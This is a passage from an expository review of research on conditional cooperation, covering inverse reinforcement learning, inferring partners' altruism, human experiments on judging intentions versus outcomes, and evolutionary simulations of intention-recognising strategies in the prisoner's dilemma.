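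If the pear is worth 1 to Red but Blue assumes 0.2, Blue adds 0.2 to Red's debit every time the situation recurs, even though Red is cooperating perfectly. With the threshold at 1, Blue starts punishing Red after the sixth pear. If the pear is worth 0.2 to Red but Blue assumes 1, Blue never objects when Red takes it. If Red left a pear, Blue would record a debit of −1, which would offset a later defection.

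The consequentialist agent makes the same mistakes, even though it doesn't use Red's rewards during play. If its designers assumed that the pear was worth 0.2 to Red, the agent learned in training that cooperation brings it both fruits, or 1.5 points a round. A cooperative Red who prefers pears leaves the agent with 1 point, which is below its threshold, so it retaliates. The cooperation-degree network would also go wrong, because its cooperative baseline would leave the pear and its defecting baseline would take it.

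An agent that doesn't know its partner's rewards could estimate them from its own. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents to do this. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to the other players' observations and actions. It uses these predictions to decide how much to help them. The paper shows how much an agent can do without seeing anyone else's rewards, but the method doesn't test whether a partner is cooperating.

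In Escape Room, one of the test games, several players must each lose a point by pulling a lever so that others can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary selfish learners never learned to pull the lever. The best of the new agents, which had learned from their own exits what the open door was worth, reached the highest possible total, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In a game about leaving enough apples for a patch to regrow, however, the agents that saw the true rewards did better than the new agents.

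All the players in those games valued the same things equally. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a version of Cleanup in which apples were worth 2 points to two of the five players and 1 point to the rest. Agents that judged others by their own values produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards, and shared it more evenly. But neither kind of agent gave more apples to the players who valued them more, so the test doesn't show whether wrong estimates would mislead an agent that tried to do so.

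In the pear example, Blue would value the pear at 0.5 for both players and conclude that it makes no difference who takes it, which is wrong whether the pear is really worth 1 or 0.2 to Red.

### Can the agent learn the rewards by watching?

Inferring rewards from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives Red zero for every outcome fits anything Red does, because it makes every policy equally good. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023), which infers the rewards of each member of a team, notes that one reward function can also lead to different behaviour when chance affects the outcomes.

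Some of this ambiguity is harmless when only one player is involved, because multiplying all of Red's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best for Red. But scale matters for the cooperative policies in the table above, because they maximise a sum of both players' rewards. The two reward functions in the pear example differ only in scale. A selfish Red who always made the best choice would behave identically under both, so Blue couldn't learn who should have the pear, however long it watched Red.

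Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees the player act optimally in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity that remains even then. They split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes any mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

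If Red takes every blue coin, for example, at least three explanations fit:

- Red wants blue coins and chooses the best action.
- Red wants to avoid blue coins and always chooses the worst action.
- Red wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to lead to blue coins.

All three predict the same moves in every state, so more observations can't distinguish them. An observer trying to act on Red's real preferences could therefore go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, whatever the observer does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the behaviour.

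Preferring the simplest explanation would probably lead to a wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner, so their lengths are nearly the same. The third needs little more than the policy itself, which any explanation has to reproduce anyway. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

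This last step is less secure than the rest because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments about how complicated human biases are. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The argument is about partners whose way of choosing is unknown. If Blue knows that Red is a program trained to maximise its score, Blue can rule out the second explanation.

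Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives. The inverse planner of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relies on one such assumption, that better actions are more likely and mistakes are random. This assumption works badly for a partner with a consistent bias. If Red always forgets about coins behind it, the planner may infer that Red doesn't want them.

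Other researchers have tried weaker assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another approach first assumes random mistakes, then adjusts the planner to fit systematically irrational behaviour. Both approaches still rely on assumptions about the planner, so they don't refute the theorem.

### Inferring rewards and altruism together

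An agent that knows neither what its partner wants nor how much its partner cares about others has two unknowns to infer from the same behaviour. If Red leaves a blue coin alone, it may care about Blue or it may simply dislike blue coins. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that an observer can separate the two by watching the same player in different groups. In their model, player *i* in a group of *n* acts on the reward

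R*ᵢ* = r*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* / (*n* − 1) × Σ r*ₖ*

Here r*ᵢ* is what the player wants for itself, λ*ᵢ* is its altruism, and the sum adds up what the other players want for themselves. A negative λ*ᵢ* means the player wants the others to do badly.

Watching one group isn't enough to determine the rewards, even if the observer already knows how altruistic each player is. A bonus for entering part of the board, with a matching penalty for leaving it, can change the rewards without changing how anyone plays. Watching a second group lets the observer test its explanations. For example, Red might leave blue coins alone when playing with Blue but take them when playing with Green, who has no use for them. Concern for Blue can explain this difference, whereas a dislike of blue coins would lead Red to avoid them in both games.

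Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the observer sees every player in two groups that differ enough, it can recover each player's altruism exactly and each player's own rewards up to a constant. For a two-player game, three players paired in all three ways may be enough. The proof assumes that the players' choices are in equilibrium and that the observer knows how random those choices are. Without knowing the randomness, the observer couldn't determine the scale of a selfish player's rewards. If Red is selfish, for example, it would behave the same if all its rewards were divided by five and it became five times as sensitive to differences in reward.

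In practice the observer has only a limited record of play, so Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods. Their preferred method first infers which policies could have produced the record, then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are close to optimal. They tested it on randomly generated three-player games, with the same amount of data for every method. On a scale where guessing at random gives an error of 1, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 when given play from several groups and 0.352 when given play from one.

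The other method assumes that the players are in equilibrium, as they were in these simulations. Its error was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. An observer can therefore learn a lot from a single group when its assumptions about the players are right, although this method did less well in four-player games.

A second experiment shows what can happen if an agent acts on rewards it hasn't separated properly. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs, and each was either selfish or slightly hostile to the others. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one chef with an artificial partner whose altruism they could set. When they based their inferences on all three pairs, making the partner more altruistic reliably helped the remaining chef. The same change didn't help when they used an earlier method with data from only one pair, and sometimes made the chef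 worse off.

These methods need far more data than an agent gets from one game with a stranger. The kitchen experiment used 1,000 records of 1,000 steps each, about as many steps as 2,000 games of Coins. The model also assumes that each player already knows what the others want.

The method assumes that a player is equally altruistic towards everyone, which is its most serious limitation for judging conditional cooperators. If Red shares with Blue but takes coins from Green because Green stole first, no single value of λ describes how Red treats both players. The method would have to infer an intermediate level of altruism or attribute the difference to what Red wants for itself.

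## How do people judge whether an ambiguous act was meant well?

People don't know one another's exact rewards either, yet they constantly judge whether someone meant to help or harm them. It is hard to tell from everyday life how they do this, because people who mean well usually also do more good. Economists and psychologists therefore run games in which chance can make the outcome differ from what a player intended, and record how the other player responds.

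### A person or a pair of dice

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, compared responses to the same act when a person chose it and when a roll of dice determined it. They paired up 112 students in Zurich to play a game once. Both players started with 12 points. The first player could give the second up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 points away. The second player could then give the first player points as a reward or use points to punish, and each point used for punishment removed 3 from the first player.

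In 33 pairs, the first player decided what to do. In the other 23, an experimenter rolled dice in front of the second player to determine the first player's act. The odds of each act matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment. All the second players saw those odds, so neither group had reason to expect worse treatment than the other.

When the first player took 6 points, the second player responded by reducing the first player's total by 8.1 points on average if the first player had chosen the act, but by only 1.4 if a dice roll had determined it. When the first player gave 6 points, the average reward was 6.6 points if the gift was chosen and 1.4 if it was determined by dice. Across all the acts, responses were about a quarter as strong when dice determined the act. All of the second players rewarded or punished at least once when the first player chose, but 30% never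 did when the dice determined the act.

People also consider what else a player could have done. Falk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one player offered another 2 points out of 10, and rejecting the offer left both with nothing. When the alternative was an even split, 44% rejected the offer, compared with only 9% when the alternative was to offer nothing.

### A good wage and bad luck

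*The Road to Hell* (Charness and Levine, 2004), published in 2007 as *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*, describes an experiment in which the outcome depended on both the first player's choice and luck, unlike when dice replace the choice. In it, 244 students in California played as firms and workers. Each firm paid a low wage of $4 or a high wage of $8, and a coin toss then raised or lowered the worker's pay by $2. The worker could spend $1 to reward the firm by adding $4 to its money or punish it by removing $4, or do neither.

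A worker could therefore end up with $6 because the coin toss raised the pay from a mean firm or lowered the pay from a generous one. In the first treatment, the toss changed only the worker's pay, so the generous firm ended up with less money than the mean firm. In the second, the worker's gain came from the firm and the worker's loss went to it, so the firm ended up with $8 in both cases.

| Wage and luck | Worker's pay | First treatment: punished / rewarded | Second treatment: punished / rewarded |
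|---|---|---|---|
| Low wage, bad luck | $2 | 25% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Low wage, good luck | $6 | 19% / 10% | 40% / 2% |
| High wage, bad luck | $6 | 3% / 39% | 9% / 14% |
| High wage, good luck | $10 | 0% / 60% | 5% / 58% |

Workers with $6 treated the two kinds of firm very differently, even when both sides' payoffs were identical. Luck made almost no difference to how often they punished a low wage, but it did affect how often they rewarded a high one, especially in the second treatment, where 58% did so after good luck and only 14% after bad luck. In that treatment, the worker's bad luck gave the firm an extra $2, so many workers may have felt that the firm had already been rewarded.

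### A fair die and a bad roll

Many people judge a partner by the outcome, as the consequentialist conditional cooperator does. They blame a partner who chose a fair die and had an unlucky roll, even when they can see which die the partner chose.

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave all the money to the roller, one usually split it evenly and one usually gave it all to the other player, but any die could produce any of these results. The other player could then raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $9, at no cost. The experimenters carried out this response in only one game in ten, so that rollers had little reason to act fairly just to avoid punishment.

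The study had 180 participants, with 30 pairs in each of three versions. In the version with three dice, choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one lowered the response by $1.47, while a selfish result instead of a fair one lowered it by $4.29. Of the 30 responders, 11 considered only the result, 14 considered both the result and the choice of die, and none considered only the choice. The other five always added $9. Nearly all of the responders could say which result each die made likely, so misunderstanding doesn't explain these responses.

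Some of the response to bad results may come from a wish to even out the payoffs. To measure this, Cushman and colleagues ran a version in which the roller had no control over the result, because they had to use a single die with equal odds of each result. A selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17. They attribute the remaining $2.12 to *control*, meaning that people hold a player responsible for a bad result if the player could have changed its probability, even if the player tried to avoid it.

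The effects of intention, unequal payoffs and control add up to about $5.80, which is also how much lower the response to a selfish split was in the third version, where the first player simply chose the split. Because control has its own effect, the missing intention can't explain all of the weaker responses to the dice in the experiment by Falk and colleagues, where the dice also took away the first player's control.

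### Repeated games with errors

In both of these games with added luck, players would not interact again. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed one intended move in eight. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8 points, depending on the version. Some players saw both their partner's intended move and the actual one, others saw only the actual move, and a third group played with no moves reversed. The table shows how often players cooperated in the last four games of a session.

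| Partner's gain from cooperation | Intended moves shown | Intended moves hidden | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| 8 points | 75% | 59% | 78% |

Showing the intended moves brought cooperation back to roughly the level without errors. The comparison covers 338 people, but the data for the condition with hidden intentions came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not assign people to all the groups at random.

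When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players who could see both followed the intended move 82% of the time. This makes sense because players in a repeated game can earn the most by ignoring accidents and responding only to intentions. The exceptions depended on how many points cooperation gave the partner. At 3 points, about 15% of players held accidental defections against their partner. At 8 points, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

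When players couldn't see their partner's intentions, 57% of their cooperative strategies depended on more than just the previous round, compared with 19% to 26% when intentions were visible. When cooperation gave 8 points, 81% of the cooperative strategies used by players who couldn't see intentions did not retaliate after a first defection. Waiting for a second defection serves much the same purpose as the threshold T in approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

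### Why do the experiments disagree?

Charness and Levine found that intentions mattered most, as did Rand and colleagues, but Cushman and colleagues found that outcomes did. The findings may differ because people were using their judgments for different purposes.

*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) tested this with 117 people and a simpler dice game. The roller divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The fair die split the money evenly two times in three, and the selfish die did so one time in three. Otherwise, the roller got everything. In one condition, the other player could add or subtract up to $2. In the second condition, that player chose whether to keep the same roller for another round or switch to a new one.

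The next table shows what people took into account in these games. The figures for Martin and Cushman are calculated from their counts of people who responded to each factor. The figures for Rand and colleagues are estimates of how common each kind of strategy was when intentions were visible.

| Experiment | Intention only | Both | Outcome only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman and colleagues, punish or reward | 0% | 47% | 37% | 17% |
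| Martin and Cushman, punish or reward | 16% | 29% | 16% | 39% |
| Martin and Cushman, stay or switch | 65% | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| Rand and colleagues, 3 points | 56% | 19% | 4% | 20% |
| Rand and colleagues, 8 points | 52% | 19% | 13% | 17% |

Martin and Cushman argue that punishment is a way of teaching. Punishing an accident can make a careless person take more care, so a habit of punishing bad results may be useful in everyday life even though it made no sense in this game. Someone choosing a partner needs to predict how that person will behave, and intentions are a better guide to this than results.

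A simpler explanation is self-interest. If rollers choose the same die again, a player can expect $1.33 in the next round from one who chose the fair die and $0.67 from one who chose the selfish die. The previous roll predicts nothing, so a player who cared only about money would ignore it when choosing a partner. A player who could only punish or reward had no money at stake. The conditions also differed in length, because only the one with partner choice had a second round. When the researchers piloted a two-round version with punishment, hardly anyone punished or rewarded, because people feared retaliation.

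The purpose of the judgment can't be the whole explanation, because the workers in Charness and Levine's experiment weren't choosing a partner either. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Schächtele, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2011) suspect that part of the explanation is how Cushman and colleagues collected responses. Cushman's players stated in advance how they would respond to all nine combinations of die and result, whereas Charness and Levine's workers responded to what had actually happened, and people may react differently to imagining a bad result than to getting one.

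Schächtele and colleagues replaced the dice with three wheels of fortune, made responses costly and had people respond to real spins. Choosing the stingy wheel instead of the fair one lowered the response by 4.0 tokens, while a stingy result lowered it by 1.2, a statistically insignificant amount. This supports their explanation, but the data came from only eight responders making 16 decisions each. When all 16 participants later gave hypothetical responses to every combination, the averages were similar to those in the real game. Martin and Cushman also asked for responses in advance in both of their conditions, and found that outcomes mattered much more in one than in the other.

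The amount at stake might also matter. In Charness and Levine's game, the wage decision and the coin toss could each change a worker's pay by $4. In the game with three dice, if the fair die gave an even split on four of its six faces and each of the other two results on one, choosing it over the selfish die raised the other player's expected share by $2.50. The roll could change that share by $5 or $10, so people who responded in proportion to the money would give the roll more weight than the choice. But the wheels had the same two-to-one ratio, and the choice mattered more there.

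The source of the luck is a more promising difference between the games. The coin toss in the wage game stood for business conditions, which the firm did not control, while the dice players chose which die to roll. In a follow-up with 96 people online, Rand and colleagues described the same random process either as an error in carrying out a move or as a lottery that the player had chosen. When a cooperative choice led to a bad result, people rated the result's intentionality 2.3 out of 7 if it was described as an error and 3.3 if it was described as a lottery.

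People therefore probably give outcomes the most weight when the other player chose the gamble and punishing that player is free. Both conditions held in the game with three dice. None of these experiments varied the cost of punishment on its own, so the effect of cost is still a guess.

### When the partner reports its own intention

Outside such games, people usually have to rely on what others say they intended. In a second experiment with 16 new participants, Schächtele and colleagues hid the choice of wheel from the responder and let the player who had made it say, after the spin, which wheel they had chosen. Players picked the stingy wheel in 104 of 128 games, up from 53 when the responder could see the choice. They told the truth 34 times and claimed to have chosen a kinder wheel 90 times.

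Responders disbelieved 62.5% of the announcements but were still too trusting. They guessed the wheel correctly 58% of the time, and would have been right 81% of the time if they had always guessed the stingy one. Claiming to have chosen the generous wheel lowered the response by about 2 tokens compared with claiming to have chosen the fair one.

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) studied a repeated game in which errors sometimes changed players' moves, and players could tell their partner which move they intended. Most messages were true, though most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when cooperation was very valuable, but reduced it when cooperation was less valuable. Lying may be less attractive in a repeated game because a player who lies can lose the partner's future cooperation.

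### Selfish or hostile?

A partner who deliberately takes more than its share may want the money or may want to cause harm. Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, studied how people judge these motives using a dictator game. One player, the dictator, could split 50 cents evenly or leave the other player, the receiver, with nothing, and the receiver had no say. Then 1,274 receivers and 1,123 uninvolved observers rated from 1 to 100 how much the dictator had wanted to earn more and, separately, how much the dictator had wanted to reduce the receiver's bonus.

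The average rating was 72.5 for self-interest and 20.5 for harm. An unfair split multiplied the odds of a higher self-interest rating by about 42, but the odds of a higher harm rating by only about 1.75. So most people thought self-interest was enough to explain an unfair split.

Harm ratings also depended on who held the money at the start. Some dictators started with the 50 cents and could give half away, while others could take half or all of it from the receiver. The final payoffs were the same, but taking roughly doubled the odds of a higher harm rating, even when the dictator took only half. The debit would be the same in both versions, but people also seem to care whether an act takes away something the other person already has.

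Participants who had scored higher on a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts, completed at least five days earlier, gave higher harm ratings to both fair and unfair dictators, but did not see dictators as more self-interested overall. The difference between giving and taking also affected their harm ratings less. *Social Reward, Punishment, and Prosociality in Paranoia* (Raihani, Martinez-Gatell and colleagues, 2020) again found higher harm ratings among more paranoid people in a study of 2,004 Americans. The paper also cites earlier work linking paranoia to less cooperation and more punishment in dictator games.

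Paranoia was related to observers' ratings in the same way as to receivers', although Raihani and Bell had expected it to matter most when the dictator's choice affected the participant personally. This suggests that paranoid people have a more negative view of others in general. The equivalent for a Bayesian agent would be a higher starting probability that any partner is hostile.

### What people learn from more rounds

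Barnby, Deeley and colleagues (2020), in *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, examined how these ratings change with experience. Participants played six rounds with each of three dictators, starting each round with 10 pence. One dictator always took half, one always took everything, and one did either with equal probability. Participants rated both motives after every round.

Among the 812 people in the first experiment, harm ratings averaged about 24 for the dictator who was always fair and 54 for the one who was always unfair. Self-interest ratings also rose with unfairness. But people can't tell from six unfair rounds whether a dictator is greedy or spiteful, because either kind would take everything every time. Repetition only makes it less likely that the dictator is choosing at random. To tell the two motives apart, people would need to see what the dictator did when hurting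 them brought no profit.

People with more paranoid thoughts gave higher harm ratings to all three dictators, and their ratings passed 60 after fewer rounds. Barnby and colleagues recruited another 1,011 people and found that neither anxiety, worry nor sensitivity to others' behaviour predicted harm ratings.

In the two experiments combined, paranoid participants' harm ratings fell more than other people's over the rounds with a fair dictator, but not with an unfair one. However, *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, which models the decisions of 1,784 people from the same experiments, links paranoia to learning less from the partner's behaviour. The two findings may be compatible, because someone who starts with a much higher rating can lower it by more even if they learn slowly.

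People's judgments also depend on who the partner is. *Paranoia and conspiracy* cites evidence that people see more harmful intent in an ambiguous act when the partner belongs to another group or has higher status. In its own experiment, participants played a trust game in which they chose how much of 50 cents to send to a pair of other players. Participants attributed more harmful intent to the pair if its members formed a cohesive group. People probably rate the same act differently because they expected different things of the partner beforehand. An agent that gave some partners a lower starting probability of being cooperative would behave similarly, and would need more good behaviour from them before it trusted them.

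### Judging a path

In all these experiments, people either saw the other player make a recognisable choice or heard a claim about it. In a game like Coins, they would first have to work out from a series of steps what the player was trying to do.

*Cooperation and competition*, Zhang's 2018 master's thesis at MIT, tests a model of how people judge whether an ambiguous act was meant well. Like the grid-game model from 2016, the model combines reasoning about intentions with a cooperative and a competitive planner. Zhang ran two online experiments, one on how people explain other players' behaviour and one on how they play. In both, the full model fit the data better than versions with parts removed.

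The result suggests that people may judge others using the same kind of reasoning they use to choose their own moves. But as with the 2016 model, outperforming reduced versions of the same model doesn't rule out a simple persistence rule.

The experiments with dice and wages raise the question of whether people would also blame a player for the accidental results of a well-meant path. For example, Red might step aside to let Blue reach a coin but block Blue's way by mistake. An inverse planner that detected the mistake would still classify Red as cooperative, but many of the people in the dice games would probably have punished Red anyway. Researchers could test this by showing people identical paths and letting chance decide whether Blue got the coin.

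## Does the ability to recognise intentions help cooperation to evolve?

Judging a partner's intentions takes memory and effort, so natural selection should favour the ability only if players who have it earn more than players who follow simpler rules. Researchers in evolutionary game theory test this by simulating populations in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The Bayesian Reciprocator spread in populations like these.

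### How a population tests a strategy

Han, Pereira and Santos (2011), in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, put an intention-recognising strategy through a test of this kind:

1. Players play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability.
2. A random player *i* compares its average payoff, *f*ᵢ, with that of another random player *j*, and copies *j*'s strategy with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ))).
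3. Very occasionally, a player switches to a random strategy instead.

The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, a player has a 50% chance of copying another player, whatever their payoffs. At β = 1, a player has an 88% chance of copying one who earns 2 points more.

If random switches are rare, a newcomer's strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next newcomer appears. In a population of 100, a newcomer that earns the same as everyone else has a 1% chance of taking over. With β at 1, a constant advantage of 0.1 points raises this chance to about 10%, and a constant disadvantage of 0.1 points lowers it to about 1 in 200,000. The researchers can use the chances for every pair of strategies to calculate how much of the time the population spends with each strategy. The winner is the strategy with the largest share of the time, though another strategy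 can still replace it from time to time.

### Adding up past moves

The agent in the 2011 study remembers its own moves and its partner's from their last M rounds together. Let P be the number of times the agent cooperated minus the number of times it defected, and let Q be the same difference for the partner. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how some variables influence others, connects these numbers to the partner's intention:

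- The partner trusts the agent with probability 1/2 + P/2M.
- A partner that trusts the agent intends to cooperate with probability *h*, and one that doesn't trust it does so with probability 1 − *h*. The agent is an optimist, so *h* is at least 1/2.
- The partner's past moves have a likelihood of 1/2 + Q/2M if it intends to cooperate and 1/2 − Q/2M if it intends to defect.

The agent cooperates if cooperation is at least as likely as defection to be the partner's intention. When Han and colleagues work this out, the network reduces to one line:

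*s*P + Q ≥ 0, where *s* = 2*h* − 1

The agent adds the total of its partner's moves to *h* times the total of its own, and cooperates unless the result is negative. If it remembers only one round and *h* is below 1, the partner's last move always decides the sign, so the strategy is exactly tit-for-tat. Any advantage over tit-for-tat must therefore come from a longer memory.

The rivals were unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The table compares the two conditional rivals with an agent that remembers two rounds and has *h* between 1/2 and 1.

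| Situation | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Intention recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accidental defection between two copies, after steady cooperation | They take turns defecting | Both defect once, then cooperate | Both cooperate in the next round |
| Against an unconditional defector | Cooperates only in the first round | Cooperates every other round | Cooperates only in the first round |
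| After its own accidental defection against an unconditional cooperator | Cooperates again | Keeps defecting | Cooperates again |

The recogniser forgives accidental defections faster than win-stay, lose-shift does, and a defector gains no more from it than from tit-for-tat. In the simulations, populations spent more time with everyone using the recogniser than with everyone using any other strategy, even when players sometimes made the opposite of the move they intended.

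The last row shows a weakness. The recogniser never exploits unconditional cooperators, so they can spread by chance through a population of recognisers, and defectors can then exploit them.

Oddly, the agent's own defections also make it more likely to defect again, because they lower P and so lead it to expect the partner to distrust it. After its own defection, the Bayesian Reciprocator instead treats a partner's refusal to cooperate as justified.

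### Identifying the partner's strategy

In Han and colleagues' next version, described in *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas* (2012), the agent tries to work out which strategy its partner is using. It learns from a corpus of recorded games played by known strategies. Each entry gives the result of the previous round and the move that the strategy made next. With a memory of one round, there are ten kinds of entry, because each of five possible results (both players cooperated, both defected, only the first cooperated, only the second cooperated, or no round has been played yet) can be followed by either of two moves.

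From the corpus, the agent learns how often each strategy makes each move in each situation. During play, it picks the strategy *I* that maximises

P(*I*) × P(*A*₁ | *I*) × P(*A*₂ | *I*) × …

where *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the partner's moves together with the situations in which it made them. The agent then makes the move with the highest expected benefit for itself against that strategy.

As long as both players cooperate, the agent can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a partner playing tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. It breaks the tie by assuming one of the two strategies that would retaliate, so it keeps cooperating. If the agent defects by accident, both of those strategies would defect in the next round. If the partner cooperates instead, the agent becomes 90% sure that the partner cooperates unconditionally, assuming it initially considered the three cooperative strategies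 and unconditional defection equally likely and 5% of moves go wrong. The agent's best response is then to defect in every round.

This version also outlasted the standard strategies, which here included generous tit-for-tat, despite errors in play and a small fitness penalty for the extra thinking. Han and colleagues attribute its success to exploiting unconditional cooperators while resisting unconditional defectors. This exploitation indirectly protects cooperation by keeping out the players that defectors exploit. But it also means that an agent good at reading intentions may use the skill against its most cooperative partners.

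### Copying a partner, more or less generously

The agent in *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) estimates its partner's strategy without a list of known strategies. It plays Bayesian tit-for-tat, here in a game with only one state. Starting with all values equally likely, it estimates the partner's chance of cooperating after the agent has cooperated (*p*) and after it has defected (*q*), then uses the most likely pair as its own chances of cooperating. A stingier variant multiplies both estimates by 1 − ν, and a more generous one multiplies the chances of defecting by 1 − γ. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, and ν and γ are both 0.25, the stingy agent cooperates with probabilities 0.6 and 0.225, and the generous one with probabilities 0.85 and 0.475.

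Patra and colleagues tested the agents against a grid of 51 by 51 fixed strategies. For each strategy, they checked whether a rare newcomer using it could earn more than the Bayesian players who made up the rest of the population. The stingy variant resisted more strategies than plain copying did. The generous variant was more successful when the benefit of cooperation was large relative to its cost.

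A strategy can resist newcomers without being cooperative. If two stingy agents each aim at three-quarters of the other's estimated cooperation, they will tend to cooperate less and less. At ν = 1, the stingy agent defects unconditionally and is very hard for a lone cooperator to displace.

Plain copying can also fail when both players use it. Suppose two Bayesian players each cooperate with probability one-half in the first round. A quarter of the time both defect, each then estimates the other's probabilities as 0 and 0, and neither ever cooperates again. An unconditional cooperator avoids this because its first move makes 1 and 1 the best estimate, so a Bayesian partner cooperates from the second round on. In long games, unconditional cooperators therefore earn more from Bayesian players than Bayesian players earn from one another, and they can invade. Once unconditional cooperators are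 common, defectors can invade too.

The same thing can happen in a game with a rich and a poor state, where any defection in the rich state sends the players to the poor one. Patra and colleagues (2025) tested three rules for returning to the rich state: both players must cooperate, at least one must, or the return is automatic. Under either of the first two rules, a Bayesian pair that starts in the poor state with two defections stays there, while an unconditional cooperator would get its partner back to the rich state. In evolutionary simulations, the Bayesian strategy still raised cooperation and kept the population in the rich state more often, but only when tit-for-tat was not among its rivals.

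Players who can recognise each other's strategies don't always end up cooperating, even when their abilities are equal. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) models two such players, who gradually adjust their strategies to earn more. Depending on where they start, they may end up both cooperating, both defecting, or in a stable state in which one exploits the other. The exploited player keeps its strategy because no small change to it would earn more. The model covers two individuals learning rather than a population.

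### Is it the recognition that helps?

A fair test would compare a recogniser with a player that has the same memory but doesn't infer anything. Han and colleagues' comparison doesn't meet this standard for the 2011 strategy, because the recogniser can look back more than one round and the conditional strategies it competes against cannot. The recogniser's rule is a weighted count of moves, so one could equally call it a forgiving form of tit-for-tat.

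Simple rules with a little more memory can do well. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a strategy, found by a learning program, that bases its moves on the previous two rounds. It copies the partner's last move, except that it forgives a defection in the first round if it cooperated itself, and tries cooperating again after two rounds of mutual defection. This rule dominated a wide range of rivals without modelling their intentions.

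*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports a much broader comparison, in which 164 strategies were pitted against one another in pairs. Players with long memories did well. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies of a strategy recognise each other. Recognition therefore helped, but a handshake only identifies copies and doesn't show how a stranger intends to behave. A handshake that includes defections may also put off a stranger who would have cooperated.

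The 2012 strategy is better evidence that recognition helps, because both it and its rivals need to remember only the previous round at each step. Unlike them, it also keeps a running judgment about which strategy it faces, and it gains by treating an unconditional cooperator differently from tit-for-tat. But it has the further advantage of a corpus that describes the strategies it will meet, much as the Bayesian Reciprocator's starting beliefs did in its simulations. Han and colleagues suggest that the corpus could stand for the inherited experience of ancestors, which is reasonable if the same strategies keep coming back.

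Testing a strategy against only a few familiar rivals can also hide its faults. The 2011 simulations, for example, didn't include a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting. A recogniser that remembers two rounds of play with this partner always finds one cooperation and one defection, so Q is 0. If the recogniser has been cooperating, P is 2 and it keeps cooperating. With the usual payoffs, the alternator then averages 4 points a round and the recogniser 1.5, while two recognisers earn 3 each. Alternators could therefore invade a population of recognisers, and once they had taken over they would average only 2.

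A longer memory makes this worse. If M is 10 and *h* is 0.75, a partner can defect in seven rounds out of every ten without losing the agent's cooperation. The agent then averages 0.9 points, less than it would get if both always defected.

Results throughout this field depend on which rival strategies a model includes. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of Cooperation and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises an article by Julian Garcia and Arne Traulsen, who argue that each discipline's habits in choosing strategies influence its models' results. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* states the limit on any single strategy more bluntly in its title.

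Recognising intentions also depends on partners behaving predictably. *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010) simulated players that inherited their probabilities of cooperating, and varied how well a player could predict its opponent. Players evolved to cooperate when opponents were predictable enough, and to defect otherwise. A player that infers intentions from past moves would face the same limit, because it can't hold a partner to account if the partner's past moves are a poor guide to its future ones.

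### What thinking costs

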